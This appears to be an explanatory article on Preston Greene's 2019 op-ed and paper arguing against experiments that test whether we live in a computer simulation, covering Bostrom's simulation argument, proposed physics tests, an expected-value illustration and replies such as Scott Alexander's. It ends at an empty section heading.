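# Preston Greene's 2019 New York Times op-ed against testing whether we live in a computer simulation

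## The simulation argument and the proposals to test it, 2002 to 2018

In August 2019 the philosopher Preston Greene published an opinion piece in The New York Times about the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our universe is a computer simulation. Physicists had proposed experiments to test the claim. Greene argued that nobody should run them, because a positive result might lead the simulators (whoever runs the simulation, if there is one) to end it. He had already made the case at length in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*. The "termination risk" of the title is the chance that the simulators end our world because of something we do, such as running a simulation probe, an experiment to test whether our world is simulated.

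Greene's warning matters only if the simulation hypothesis has a real chance of being true and someone could test it. The argument that it might be true comes from philosophy, and the argument that it could be tested comes from a few physics papers.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the simulation argument in 2003, after a draft had circulated for a couple of years. He began by supposing that some civilizations like ours survive long enough to command enormous computing power, a stage he called "posthuman". They could then run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of their own past with conscious inhabitants.

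Posthumans might run these simulations for entertainment, but Greene puts more weight on research. A posthuman historian could study what caused the First World War by rerunning 1914 with one thing changed, which historians today cannot do. Seeing any trend would take a very large number of runs. Greene uses the term "counterfactual historical simulation" for a research simulation that varies past conditions to learn what would have happened.

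Calling simulated people "conscious" assumes what philosophers call substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the structure of a computation and not on the material that carries it out. On this view, a computer that reproduced the right processes would have experiences as a brain does. Greene says that most people working in the philosophy of mind accept this. Anyone who rejects it can also reject the simulation argument, because simulated people would then have no experiences, and our own experiences would show that we are not simulated people.

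Suppose that of a thousand civilizations at roughly our stage, 990 die out early, nine survive but have no interest in simulating their past, and one runs a million ancestor simulations. This gives a million simulated histories and a thousand original ones. If each history holds about the same number of people, then about 999 in every 1,000 people with experiences like ours live in a simulation. More generally, if civilizations run an average of *s* ancestor simulations each, including those that run none, the simulated share is *s*/(*s* + 1). A million simulations is a plausible number for an interested civilization. Greene conservatively estimates that one computer, built on principles we already understand, could run the whole of human history a million times every second.

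Bostrom needs one more premise, which he calls the bland indifference principle, to get from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated." Under this principle, if simulated lives greatly outnumber unsimulated ones and we cannot tell from our experience which kind we have, our confidence that we are simulated should equal the share of lives that are simulated.

So the only way to keep that confidence low is to keep *s* low, and there are two ways for that to happen. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, states the result as a claim that at least one of three things is true:

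1. Our species will very probably go extinct before it reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument does not show which of the possibilities is true, but it does rule out believing both that our descendants may well run many ancestor simulations and that we are surely not in one.

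Philosophers have attacked the indifference principle, as Brian Weatherson did in the year the paper came out. Another recurring objection is that we might be the originals, living before any simulations are run. Bostrom answers that simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either, so if everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they were originals, almost everyone would be wrong. A third objection is that our evidence about computers comes from inside the world whose status is in doubt. The reply is that if we are in a simulation, the simulation hypothesis is true, and if we are not, the evidence is good and the counting argument holds.

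By Greene's account, Bostrom originally recommended splitting one's confidence among the three possibilities, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three. In 2025 Bostrom said only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability", and preferred not to name a number. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* reported that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson put the odds at 50-50 while moderating a public debate in New York in 2016.

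### Shutdown as an extinction risk

The idea that a simulation might end is as old as the simulation argument. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. It listed the sudden disasters in rough order of probability, which Bostrom offered as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and "We're living in a simulation and it gets shut down" third, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses.

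In the two-paragraph entry, Bostrom wrote that the decision to shut us down might be "prompted by our actions or by exogenous factors", and gave no example of an action that would prompt a shutdown. He expected readers to find the entry frivolous next to nuclear war, but argued that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest until somebody refuted the simulation argument.

The same paper takes a view of risk that is relevant to Greene's later op-ed. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet be sure. On this view, a danger deserves precautions if it has some probability given what is known at the time, even if it later turns out not to be real.

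Bostrom's 2003 paper had already argued that something we do could lead the simulators to end our world. All the computing inside a simulation, including any simulations its inhabitants run, ultimately takes place on machines at the basement level, the unsimulated world. A simulated civilization that became posthuman might therefore take too much computing power to keep running. In that case, Bostrom wrote, we should expect the simulators to stop our simulation when we are about to reach that stage. His argument concerned technology a long way off, not physics experiments.

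### Looking for the grid

The best-known proposal to test whether we live in a simulation came from Beane, Davoudi and Savage, three physicists who professionally simulate small pieces of the universe. They posted their paper, *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, online in 2012, two years before a journal published it. Greene recalls that most major news organizations had covered the proposal by the end of 2012.

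Their field is lattice quantum chromodynamics. Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the strong nuclear force, which holds protons, neutrons and nuclei together. Its equations are too hard to solve directly, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a regular grid of points, and compute the fields only at those points. The simulated regions are a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton), with points about a tenth of a femtometre apart. The computation required grows roughly as the fifth power of the region's width, and halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. Even so, Beane and colleagues extrapolated the growth in computing resources to regions the size of a cell and then of a human being, and asked what the inhabitants of a universe built this way might notice.

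A grid limits how much energy a particle can carry. In quantum physics a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and a grid cannot represent a wave that wiggles between one point and the next. The equations show the same thing. In continuous space the energy *E* of a massless particle simply equals its momentum, in suitable units. On a cubic grid with spacing *b*, the rule for a massless boson (the family of particles that includes light) becomes

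sinh²(*bE*/2) = sin²(*bk*ₓ/2) + sin²(*bk*ᵧ/2) + sin²(*bk*_z/2),

where the *k*'s are the momentum in each of the three grid directions. For long wavelengths this agrees with the ordinary rule, and nobody would see a difference. But a sine never exceeds 1, so the energy has a ceiling, somewhere around 1/*b*.

The maximum energy also depends on direction. Only one term on the right-hand side contributes for a particle moving along one axis of the grid, while three contribute for a particle moving along the diagonal of the cube, making its maximum energy about 50% higher. As far as anyone can tell, real space has no preferred directions, whereas a gridded space does, and they show most clearly at energies near the maximum.

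The best place to look for a ceiling on particle energy is among the most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles that reach Earth from space. Their numbers fall off sharply at the top of the energy range. The ordinary physical explanation is that protons with enough energy lose some of it in collisions with the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe. A grid could also produce a cutoff, in which case the highest-energy rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

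Even without such a pattern, the existence of very energetic cosmic rays limits how coarse the grid can be, because particles that we observe could not exist if the spacing were too wide. Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing must be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 10⁻²⁷ metres, which corresponds to an energy of at least 10¹¹ GeV (billions of electronvolts). That is about a hundred billion times finer than the grids physicists use now. They also derive limits from precision measurements of the electron and the muon, its heavier relative, but these are hundreds to thousands of times weaker.

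A failure to find the cubic pattern would show little. If the grid spacing were well below the limit, the pattern would be undetectable, because collisions with the microwave background, which produce the ordinary cutoff, would remove the particles that might have revealed it. The proposal also assumes an early, crude simulation that uses the least computationally demanding method of putting particles on a grid. Physicists already know how to remove many of the resulting errors, and Beane and colleagues concede that few simulations beyond the very earliest would leave them in. Bostrom goes further and doubts that the simulators would use a uniform grid, since covering the whole observable universe with one would waste a huge amount of computing power.

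A positive result would also need careful interpretation. A cubic pattern would be strong evidence of a grid, but not necessarily of a simulation, because physicists have considered that space could be made of discrete points without being simulated.

Beane and colleagues remain hopeful in principle. They reason that simulators with finite resources must use a finite spacing, so the simulated could perhaps always discover them. They don't discuss whether that would be dangerous. They come closest in a footnote, where they write instead that if observations did fit a simulation, it would become interesting to think about communicating with the simulator, or even about "manipulating or controlling the simulation itself".

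### Catching the world being rendered

In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues began with an analogy to video games, which save computation by drawing only what the player is looking at. They reasoned that if our world runs on a system with limited resources, it might save computation in the same way, settling details only when information becomes available to a conscious observer.

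The tests that Campbell and colleagues propose are variations on the double-slit experiment. When particles are sent one at a time through two slits, they build up a striped interference pattern on a screen, as waves would. If detectors record which slit each particle went through, the stripes vanish. In the simplest proposed test, the detectors stay on but nothing records their output. Campbell and colleagues predict that the stripes will return, because nobody could ever learn the paths. Standard quantum theory predicts no stripes, because the detectors disturb the particles whether or not anyone keeps the data. In a more elaborate version, the experimenters store the screen data and the path data on separate USB drives, destroy half of the path drives at random, and only then look at the screen data. The test would succeed if stripes appeared only in the screen data whose matching path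 drives had been destroyed.

The most elaborate design lets an experimenter see where one photon of a linked pair has landed and then decide, some seconds later, whether to record its partner's path. Campbell and colleagues assume that a good virtual reality must stay consistent and keep its inhabitants from noticing what it is, and they want to create a situation in which it cannot do both. Nobody had performed this experiment when they wrote in June 2017.

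This is quite different from Bostrom's hypothesis, in which the people in an ancestor simulation are part of the program. Here, conscious observers are more like players whose decisions may come from outside the simulation. The paper is still relevant to Greene's worry because it supposes a system built to avoid detection and tries to defeat it, but does not discuss what might happen to us if that worked.

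### The reported disproof of 2017

A few months later, news outlets reported that physicists had settled the matter the other way, based on a technical result about metals and magnets. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, studied the limits of quantum Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods for simulating quantum matter on ordinary computers. The method rewrites a quantum system as many possible configurations, gives each one a weight, and samples them at random in proportion to their weights. This works well when the weights can serve as probabilities. For many systems, however, some weights are negative or complex, and the method becomes too slow to be practical. Physicists call this the sign problem.

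Changing how a system is described sometimes removes the negative weights. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain systems no local change, meaning one that mixes only nearby parts of the system, can remove them. Their main example is a family of states that occur at very low temperatures in strong magnetic fields, where disturbances travel around the edge of the material in one direction only. A local description with no negative weights would require every disturbance to have a partner travelling the other way on the same edge. These materials have no such partners, so no such description can exist.

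The preprint's argument does not address whether we live in a simulation, but the University of Oxford opened its 2017 press release, *Gravitational twists help theoretical physicists shed light on quantum complexity*, with that question. The university added that merely storing the information about a few hundred electrons would take a memory with more atoms than the universe contains, and closed by suggesting that the work might reassure people who worry about being part of an alien experiment. Headlines announcing a disproof followed. Ringel himself made the connection in Popular Science's *Good news! We’re probably not living in a computer simulation*, saying that a phenomenon no classical computer can simulate would mean that we are not inside a huge classical computer. But he also said that the claim would completely dissolve if the simulators had quantum computers.

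That concession undermines most of the disproof. In *Because you asked*, a blog post from October 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson identified four gaps between the paper and the headlines, each enough to defeat the claimed disproof. The result covers only one family of simulation methods, and only local fixes within that family. Nobody had proved that classical computers cannot simulate quantum ones efficiently by some other method. The simulators might have a quantum computer. Even with a classical one, they could let the simulation run slowly, since one that took a trillion years to compute each second of our time would feel no different from inside.

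Greene's objection would hold even if all four gaps were closed. Simulating a whole world is a different task from simulating what its inhabitants observe. Ringel and Kovrizhin's theorem concerns how hard it is to compute the full behavior of a quantum system, but the simulators of an ancestor simulation need not compute every electron in a cold piece of metal. They only need the laboratory's instruments to show plausible readings when someone checks. To prove that our world is unsimulated, a physicist would have to show that no program could produce the pattern of observations we actually have. Greene doubts that any experiment could establish this, because in a simulation the experiment's results would be part of the program.

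## What Greene argued in the op-ed and in the paper behind it

If no experiment can prove that our world is unsimulated, a simulation probe can teach us something only by showing that we are in a simulation. Greene thinks this makes probes not worth the risk. He argued this at length in the *Erkenntnis* paper, which came out online in November 2018 and in print in 2020. The op-ed of August 10, 2019 was a short version for the general public.

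### The op-ed

Greene opened with reasons to take the simulation hypothesis seriously. According to Simanaitis Says' *Reality a Simulation??*, a blog post from the following week, he imagined simulations so sophisticated that the people in them believe they are real, and asked whether this had already happened. He credited Bostrom with the idea and quoted the entrepreneur Elon Musk as a believer in it. Musk put the odds that we are not simulated at "one in billions".

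Greene then gave "a few examples" of possible tests, according to Edge's *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) gives the example that the microwave background radiation might look different in a simulation. In his paper, Greene discusses a different test, the search for signs of a grid in high-energy cosmic rays. Cosmic rays also came up in his conversation with the journalist Robert Wright that October, which was later reissued in Wright's podcast episode *Golden Oldie*.

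Greene wrote that nobody had run any of these experiments and that he hoped nobody ever would, because they could annihilate our universe. It is hard to say what abstaining would involve for cosmic rays. Beane and colleagues took their limit on the grid spacing from particles that observatories had already detected, and astronomers would record cosmic rays even if nobody had heard of the simulation argument. Presumably Greene's advice is not to search the records for a cubic pattern.

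Greene based his warning on a comparison with medical research. Patients in a drug trial must not know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. If they find out, he wrote, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. Similarly, he argued, if an advanced civilization created our universe for research, it is reasonable to assume that its researchers need us not to know that we live in a simulation, and they might end it if we proved that we do.

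A probe might also find no sign of a simulation, which would prove nothing. (Roughly) Daily's *Toto, I’ve a feeling we’re not in Kansas anymore* quotes Greene's conclusion that the results would therefore be "interesting only when they are dangerous". Greene granted that learning we live in a simulation would have considerable value, but he thought the harm of risking the universe would be many times greater.

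He also complained that, as far as he knew, no physicist proposing these experiments had considered the hazard. This surprised him, since Bostrom had named simulation shutdown as a possible cause of human extinction. The complaint is fair in the case of both Beane and colleagues and Campbell and colleagues. According to Switchel Philosopher's *Are we living in a simulation?* (2019), the op-ed ended by asking whether the experiments are really worth the risk.

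### The drug-trial comparison

Doctors run plenty of useful trials in which patients know what treatment they are getting. Patients will almost certainly notice whether they have had surgery or physiotherapy, so researchers who compare the two don't try to hide it. This knowledge matters a lot if the researchers ask patients how much pain they feel, because expectations affect the answer, but much less if they count deaths. So a trial may still be worth finishing after patients find out which treatment they are getting, depending on what the researchers want to measure.

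The same ought to hold for a simulation. Simulators studying whether a different peace treaty in 1919 would have prevented the Second World War would have had their answer long before anyone proposed a test. Simulators interested in the twenty-first century would lose their data only if the discovery changed how people behaved. Greene includes this condition in the paper, where he says the discovery spoils the simulation if it significantly affects the course of human history. He leaves it out of the drug-trial comparison, and philosophers who later replied to him disputed whether the effect would be large.

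Robitzki, in the Futurism article *Simulation Theory “May Cause the Annihilation of our Universe”*, described the comparison as a double-blind trial, in which neither the subjects nor the experimenters know who is getting the drug. Greene's argument requires only that the subjects not know, since the simulators would know that they are running a simulation.

Ending a simulation also differs morally from canceling a trial, because it would end the lives of everyone in it. Simulators with morals like ours would have a strong reason not to do that. Greene replies in the paper that people today disagree so widely about morality that we can't predict what posthumans would think permissible, so we can't rule out termination on moral grounds.

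### Why simulators might end a world that found out

In the op-ed, Greene assumes that our universe might be a research project. In the paper, he argues for this based on how many simulations each purpose requires. Research like the rerunning of 1914 takes a very large number, while someone who wants to experience the First World War for fun needs only one, or a few. People today are interested in simulations for both reasons, so Greene starts by assuming that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in an entertainment one. Because nobody in our world has invented advanced simulation technology yet, a research simulation with us in it would be about the simulators' past, making it a counterfactual historical simulation.

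Greene's count of simulations is rough. One viewer needs only one simulation, but a civilization might have billions of viewers and very few historians. His conclusion could still hold if the count is somewhat wrong, because even a small chance of termination may be enough to support it.

He then explains why a discovery would ruin the research. A counterfactual historical simulation is useful because its inhabitants behave as real people would have under the changed conditions. Real people, at the basement level, could never truly discover that they were in a simulation. If simulated people do discover it and react strongly, their history is no longer what the simulators meant to study. Greene's example is a simulation of how world wars affect the development of political systems. Once its inhabitants learned that they were simulated, the simulators couldn't tell which political changes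 came from the wars and which came from the discovery.

Greene uses the same reasoning to distinguish probes from philosophy. A successful probe makes a simulation differ from the world it imitates. Philosophical writing about the simulation argument doesn't, because people at the basement level would also come up with the argument and write papers and op-eds about it.

The simulators might prefer to repair the simulation and let it continue. Greene considers repairs when discussing simulations that start running their own simulations. Programmers today usually terminate and restart a misbehaving program because they find this simpler and safer than having it modify itself. He admits that advanced programmers might work differently, but argues that a large repair, such as new laws of physics or a change to the inhabitants' psychology, would make the simulation irrelevant to the simulators'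 question, leaving them little reason to keep it.

Greene allows an exception if the simulators are running our world to see what happens when people discover that they are in a simulation, because a successful test would then give them the data they wanted. He doesn't estimate how common such simulations would be. He describes termination as one of many possibilities, but says it deserves attention because current practice suggests it and because the outcome would be so bad.

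### Russian roulette and the Large Hadron Collider

Suppose you tried to find out whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, you have weak evidence that it is empty, which Greene calls the "boring" result. If it does fire, which is the "shocking" result, you have proof that it was loaded, but you are dead. Nobody should test a gun this way without a very strong reason to want the boring result. A probe that finds nothing is boring in the same sense, since it gives at best weak evidence that we are not in a simulation. So any case for running probes must rest on what we would gain from the shocking result.

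The comparison to Russian roulette makes the danger look more certain than it is, because a bullet does its damage automatically, while the simulators would have to decide to end our world. The shocking result may also be less conclusive than Greene supposes. He argues that if a probe detects an abnormality, we must be in a simulation, because the abnormality is either a real feature of the simulated world or an illusion produced by its program. He leaves out the possibility that we are at the basement level and have found some unfamiliar physics, such as a space made of discrete points.

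Greene uses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to show how much risk scientists normally accept. Before it was finished, members of the public worried that its collisions might produce microscopic black holes and destroy the world. A 2003 safety study found that the collisions posed no threat. Greene asks what would have happened if it had found a 1% chance of disaster, or even 0.001%. He thinks the physicists would have needed extreme benefits to justify going ahead, and proof that no safer research could provide them. His general principle is that it is not rational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly improbable that it would destroy us.

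He then imagines a proposal for a new experiment at the collider. The experiment will very probably find nothing interesting, but if it succeeds, it will reveal a shocking truth about the universe and may also annihilate the universe. Greene doubts that people would tolerate this, and suspects that they are more lenient about simulation tests because the simulation hypothesis sounds like science fiction. Physicists who take the hypothesis seriously enough to test it can't use that excuse.

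The comparison is weakest on evidence. For the collider's safety study, physicists could use known physics to predict what the collisions would do, but nobody can predict what simulators would do. Greene concludes that we should be careful because we can't show that the risk is exceedingly small. A physicist could answer that we also have no good reason to put it as high as 0.001%.

### An illustration with numbers

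Greene gives no formula for the value of a probe, but it is easy to write one down, and the invented numbers below illustrate what his argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that we are in a simulation, *q* the chance that the probe detects it if we are, and *t* the chance that the simulators end our world after a detection. Let *V* be the value of knowing that we are in a simulation and *L* the loss if our world ends. There are three outcomes:

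- The probe detects nothing. This has probability 1 − *pq* and, if we follow Greene in treating the boring result as negligible, a value of 0.
- The probe detects the simulation and the simulators let us continue. This has probability *pq*(1 − *t*) and value *V*.
- The probe detects the simulation and the simulators end it. This has probability *pqt* and value −*L*.

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives the expected value of the probe:

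*pq*[(1 − *t*)*V* − *tL*].

The expression is negative whenever *t* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so somebody who was 99% sure that the simulators would leave us alone should still refuse to run the probe. An *L* of 1,000 is low for the loss of a universe. If *L* is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of termination is enough to make the expression negative.

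As long as *p* and *q* are above zero, they don't affect whether the answer is positive or negative. A physicist can't defend a probe by saying that we are probably not in a simulation, because that makes the benefit and the harm less likely in the same proportion.

They do affect the size of the expected value, however, which matters if a null result is worth something. Physicists learn about nature from measurements of cosmic rays, for example, whether or not the measurements reveal a grid. If *p* is one third, *q* is one in a million and *t* is 10%, with *V* and *L* still at 1 and 1,000, the expected value is about −0.000033. Ordinary scientific results would offset that if they were worth one thirty-thousandth as much as learning that we are in a simulation. With *L* at a billion, the expected value is about −33, which no ordinary result would offset.

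One could also dispute the values of *V* and *L*. Greene considers whether the simulators might reward us for discovering the truth, which would raise *V*. He says this could justify probes in principle, but he knows of nobody who has seriously defended them on this ground. A referee suggested that the end of a simulation might be less bad than the destruction of a basement-level world, since conscious life would continue elsewhere and other simulations might contain people very like us. Greene answers that many cosmologists believe an unsimulated universe would also probably hold much other life and, if infinite, beings just like us. But we would not usually call our own destruction a minor loss for that reason.

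### The charge that this is Pascal's Wager

Greene's argument relies on a small chance of an enormous loss, which reminds many people of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the possible loss is finite. (Roughly) Daily introduced the op-ed as an updated and inverted version of the Wager, and Greene says in the paper that this comparison is the most prominent response he has met. He goes through the standard objections to Pascal and argues that they don't apply to his own argument.

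Some critics of Pascal's Wager give God's existence a probability of zero, which removes any expected reward. Greene has no objection to readers doing the same with the simulation hypothesis, because anyone who is certain that we are not in a simulation already knows how a test will turn out and has no reason to run one.

Greene treats the loss of our world as very large but finite. His argument therefore avoids the objections that infinite value makes no sense or that it breaks the calculation.

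The most familiar objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. If every god offers an infinite reward, then any chance of pleasing any of them has infinite expected value, and we can't use expected value to choose between them. We can compare finite values. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so we can still apply the argument when possible simulators have opposite wishes.

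The reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid. But it doesn't show that simulators who would end a world for discovering it is simulated are more likely than simulators who would end one for failing to discover it. Greene's evidence on this point is how people do research and write programs today. He accepts that the practical conclusion depends on whether one agrees with the probabilities and values, so the paper's conclusion is milder than the op-ed's. In the paper he writes that probes "may have negative expected value" and that scientists who want to run them must take the termination risk into account, whereas in the op-ed he hoped that nobody would ever run them.

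### The risk of building our own simulations

Much of the paper is about another way we could get our world terminated, which is to create ancestor simulations ourselves. Greene gives the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To stop simulations from piling up inside one another, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it. Margaret can't tell whether she is the original or a copy, but she knows that the original finished writing the program, because otherwise there could be no copies. If she decides to run it, the original, who has the same reasons, probably does too. In that case there are millions of copies, and Margaret is almost certainly one of them and about to die. If she decides against it, the original probably does too, in which case there are no copies and she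 must be the original, who could have run the program safely. Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about one's situation, she shouldn't run it. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice would bring about, may give no stable answer, because whichever way she leans, her estimate of the danger shifts to favor the other choice. Greene thinks that running the program would be irrational, and that Margaret probably shouldn't have written it.

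Our own situation is less clear-cut, because we don't know that our simulators would terminate us for running ancestor simulations. They might allow several levels of nested simulation. But we couldn't know how many levels they allow or whether ours is the last, and the harm of our world ending would far outweigh the benefit of running the simulations. Greene therefore thinks Margaret's reasoning is the right starting point for us too.

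Greene argues that ancestor simulations are dangerous because of the computing power they use, as in Bostrom's 2003 warning, and not because of what we might learn about our world. If simulated people can run ancestor simulations, so can the people inside those, and the demand on the basement-level computer grows without limit unless something stops it. Greene considers other advanced technology less risky because it uses a bounded amount of computing power that the simulators could in principle predict. Simulators who ran our world for entertainment would face the same problem as researchers. This risk is further away than the risk from testing whether we live in a simulation, since physicists could run some of those tests now and nobody can yet build an ancestor simulation.

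Refusing to build ancestor simulations, unlike refusing to run a probe, also bears on whether we are in a simulation. If we refuse for reasons that a basement-level civilization would share, then that civilization probably refuses too, and we are probably not in a simulation. Greene himself concludes that, applied to the actual world, the model implies that we should believe we are at the basement level. He doesn't say how this affects his case against probes, but it lowers *p* in the formula above. The expected value of a probe stays negative, but the loss becomes smaller, and a modest scientific benefit could outweigh it.

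## Press coverage and the first public replies, 2019 to 2020

Greene's argument had a few specialist readers before the op-ed. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), posted online that May, summarized the warnings about testing whether we live in a simulation and about building ancestor simulations. Like Greene, it argued that undeniable glitches could lead the simulators to shut us down and that philosophical speculation could not. But it also predicted that most simulations would end within a few hundred years anyway, after their inhabitants either developed superhuman artificial intelligence or suffered a global catastrophe. If so, a test puts a few centuries at risk rather than the whole future, which is a smaller but still enormous loss.

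The op-ed brought the argument to the general public, and other sites soon published shortened versions of it. Simanaitis Says repeated the drug-trial comparison without questioning it, adding only that Nietzsche used to be the one who gave the site's writer the jitters.

Greene had written that experiments "could cause the annihilation of our universe." The headline of Robitzki's article for Futurism kept the phrase about annihilation but named "simulation theory" as the possible cause. Greene was worried about the experiments, not the theory, so anyone who read only the headline would have misunderstood his warning.

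The article itself is more accurate, since Robitzki says we should stop looking for evidence. He left out Greene's point that a null result would prove nothing, and without it, it is hard to see why the tests aren't worth a small risk. He added that Musk and the hacker George Hotz wanted to test the hypothesis and perhaps "escape", and that the simulators might reboot us instead of deleting us. The page also linked to another Futurism story, headlined "Sorry, Elon. Physicists Say We Definitely Aren't Living in a Computer Simulation", which would make Greene's warning unnecessary if it were true.

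### What the knowledge would do to people

Ann Althouse (2019), a retired law professor, replied on her blog two days after the op-ed. She thought that knowing we are "only somebody else's simulation" would disrupt how we care about ourselves and other people. She expected to carry on, perhaps more carefree, but worried about later generations. Greene assumes that the knowledge would be valuable. If Althouse is right, its value (*V* in the formula above) could be negative, and probes would then be a bad idea even if no simulator ever shut down a simulation.

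Althouse also thought that Greene undervalued a null result. Very smart people were saying that we almost certainly live in a simulation, and she feared that the idea could spread as belief in God has and lead to nihilism. A test that found nothing would give people some assurance. Since nearly every test would find nothing, even a small benefit could matter a lot. But a null result is weak evidence, so people who understood it shouldn't feel much better.

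Her last point was that simulators would be more likely to keep the simulation going if they saw us conclude that we are not simulated. On Greene's account, that conclusion would not help us. People at the basement level would also come to believe the simulation hypothesis, so our believing it does not harm the simulation, and a null result would have no harm to undo.

Switchel Philosopher read the comments on the op-ed and found many of them informative or amusing, but none that gave Greene's concerns much support. The blogger wasn't worried about the experiments either, as long as taxpayers didn't pay for them. Many commenters said that a simulator is a god under another name, but the blogger disagreed, arguing that people who speak of God admit they can't understand him, whereas people who speak of simulators think they do understand them, because we write simulations ourselves. The blogger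 called this hubris and worried about where it could lead, quoting a commenter on Althouse's blog who feared that anyone who thinks of other people as simulations will find it easy to kill them.

The charge of hubris applies more strongly to Greene's method than the blogger seems to have noticed, because Greene predicts what simulators would do from what programmers do today. He has nothing better to go on, but his prediction could still be poor.

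### Alexander on faked results

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the most detailed reply, "Don't Fear the Simulators", on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on August 21. He argued that simulators who could notice us discovering the simulation could also prevent the discovery.

The simulators would need something to monitor us if they were to end our world because of a discovery. Alexander thinks we should expect that anyway, since a civilization that can simulate billions of minds could have one of them keep watch with almost no effort. The monitor would know everything that happens here, including which experiments physicists are planning. "It probably reads the New York Times," he writes. If the simulators cared about the result, they could correct the flaw before anyone measured it, or make the instruments report the wrong data. Greene's argument therefore works only if the simulators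 notice the moment we find them out but can't act on a warning published years ahead in a major newspaper.

Greene could answer Alexander that repairs can spoil a simulation for research, but he had large repairs in mind, and a false reading in one detector is tiny. The false reading would even keep the simulation closer to the history it imitates, because the same experiment at the basement level would find nothing. Greene's objection to the reported disproof of 2017 also supports Alexander's argument, in which the simulators need only get the observations right.

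Alexander's example makes the repair look easy. He imagines that the simulators got the cosmic background radiation wrong and could simply correct it. Greene's paper instead discusses cosmic rays, where the telltale pattern would come from the grid on which the simulators compute everything. Replacing the grid in the middle of a run might be very hard. But particles at the highest energies are rare, so the simulators could keep the grid and hide the pattern by changing the directions from which a few of these particles seem to arrive.

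If simulators fake results, a probe is less likely to detect anything, which lowers *q* in the formula but doesn't affect whether the expected value is negative. Greene could therefore accept the whole argument and still say that a successful probe would do more harm than good.

However, the argument also bears on *t*, the chance of termination after a detection. If a probe found evidence of a simulation, the simulators must have failed to prevent it, probably because they aren't watching or don't mind. In either case, they wouldn't shut us down for it. The dangerous simulators would be those who watch for a discovery but can't or won't interfere to prevent it. One commenter on Alexander's post imagined students who fail their assignment if they touch the simulation after it starts or if its history departs too far from a real world's. Such simulators are possible, but they are a narrower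 group than Greene's argument suggests.

Other commenters doubted that anyone would be watching. Some who had written simulations described starting a huge number of runs and looking only at the combined results. Simulators who worked like this might throw out our data afterwards, but that wouldn't harm us because our world would already have ended.

A commenter called Vitor objected that someone could read every bit of a computer's memory without knowing what the bits mean. Vitor cited Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no single method can tell, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. Whether the inhabitants have found out may be such a property. Another commenter replied that the simulators could pause the program for as long as they needed to inspect it. A third sketched a monitor that checks the simulation at every step and, if a question takes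 too long to settle, can refer the decision whether to delete the universe to the simulators. That design should worry us more than Alexander's monitor, because an automatic check might be able to flag a faulty run but not repair it.

### Earlier runs and faithful copies

Alexander's next argument doesn't depend on anyone monitoring the simulation. Each simulating civilization would run thousands or millions of worlds, and ours is presumably not the first in which somebody thought of this test. He asks whether the simulators really destroy every world at the same stage and never think of fixing the flaw or adding a fail-safe.

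This is a problem for Greene, because his argument that we may be in a research simulation depends on researchers needing a great many runs. If they planned, say, a million runs and fixed the problem after the first hundred, Bostrom's indifference reasoning would put our chance of being in a faulty run at one in ten thousand. Simulators who never fixed it would get no usable data about anything after the first successful probe. They might accept that if they were studying an earlier period, but then they would have little reason to let any run go on this long. Greene ends his paper by hoping that our simulation, if we are in one, is advanced enough that no probe will ever succeed, and Alexander's argument gives us some reason to expect that it is.

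He also argues that a faithful simulation must include people thinking about simulations. Every civilization probably does this at some stage, including the real one that ours is supposed to copy, and the simulators have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves. They can't panic whenever a simulated philosopher raises the subject, any more than when a simulation develops science or religion.

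Greene already accepts this in his paper, so he exempts philosophical writing from the termination risk. Alexander was answering a view that the op-ed seemed to express but that Greene rejects in the paper. One can take Alexander's argument further than he did. Physicists in the unsimulated, basement-level world would presumably run probes too, unless someone persuaded them not to, and they would find nothing. A faithful simulation of our century would therefore have to include probes that find nothing, and simulators who wanted one would have to plan for that from the start.

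Another commenter, Theodore Ehrenborg, objected that Greene's argument implies too much. Simulating one person in one room for a week takes far less computation than simulating a universe, so there may be many more one-room simulations. Anyone who took the termination risk seriously should then be afraid to open the front door, in case nothing behind it has been simulated. Greene has a partial defense, since researchers can't learn how world wars affect political systems by simulating one room. But he would have to show that simulations for that sort of research outnumber the one-room simulations.

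### Greene's answers

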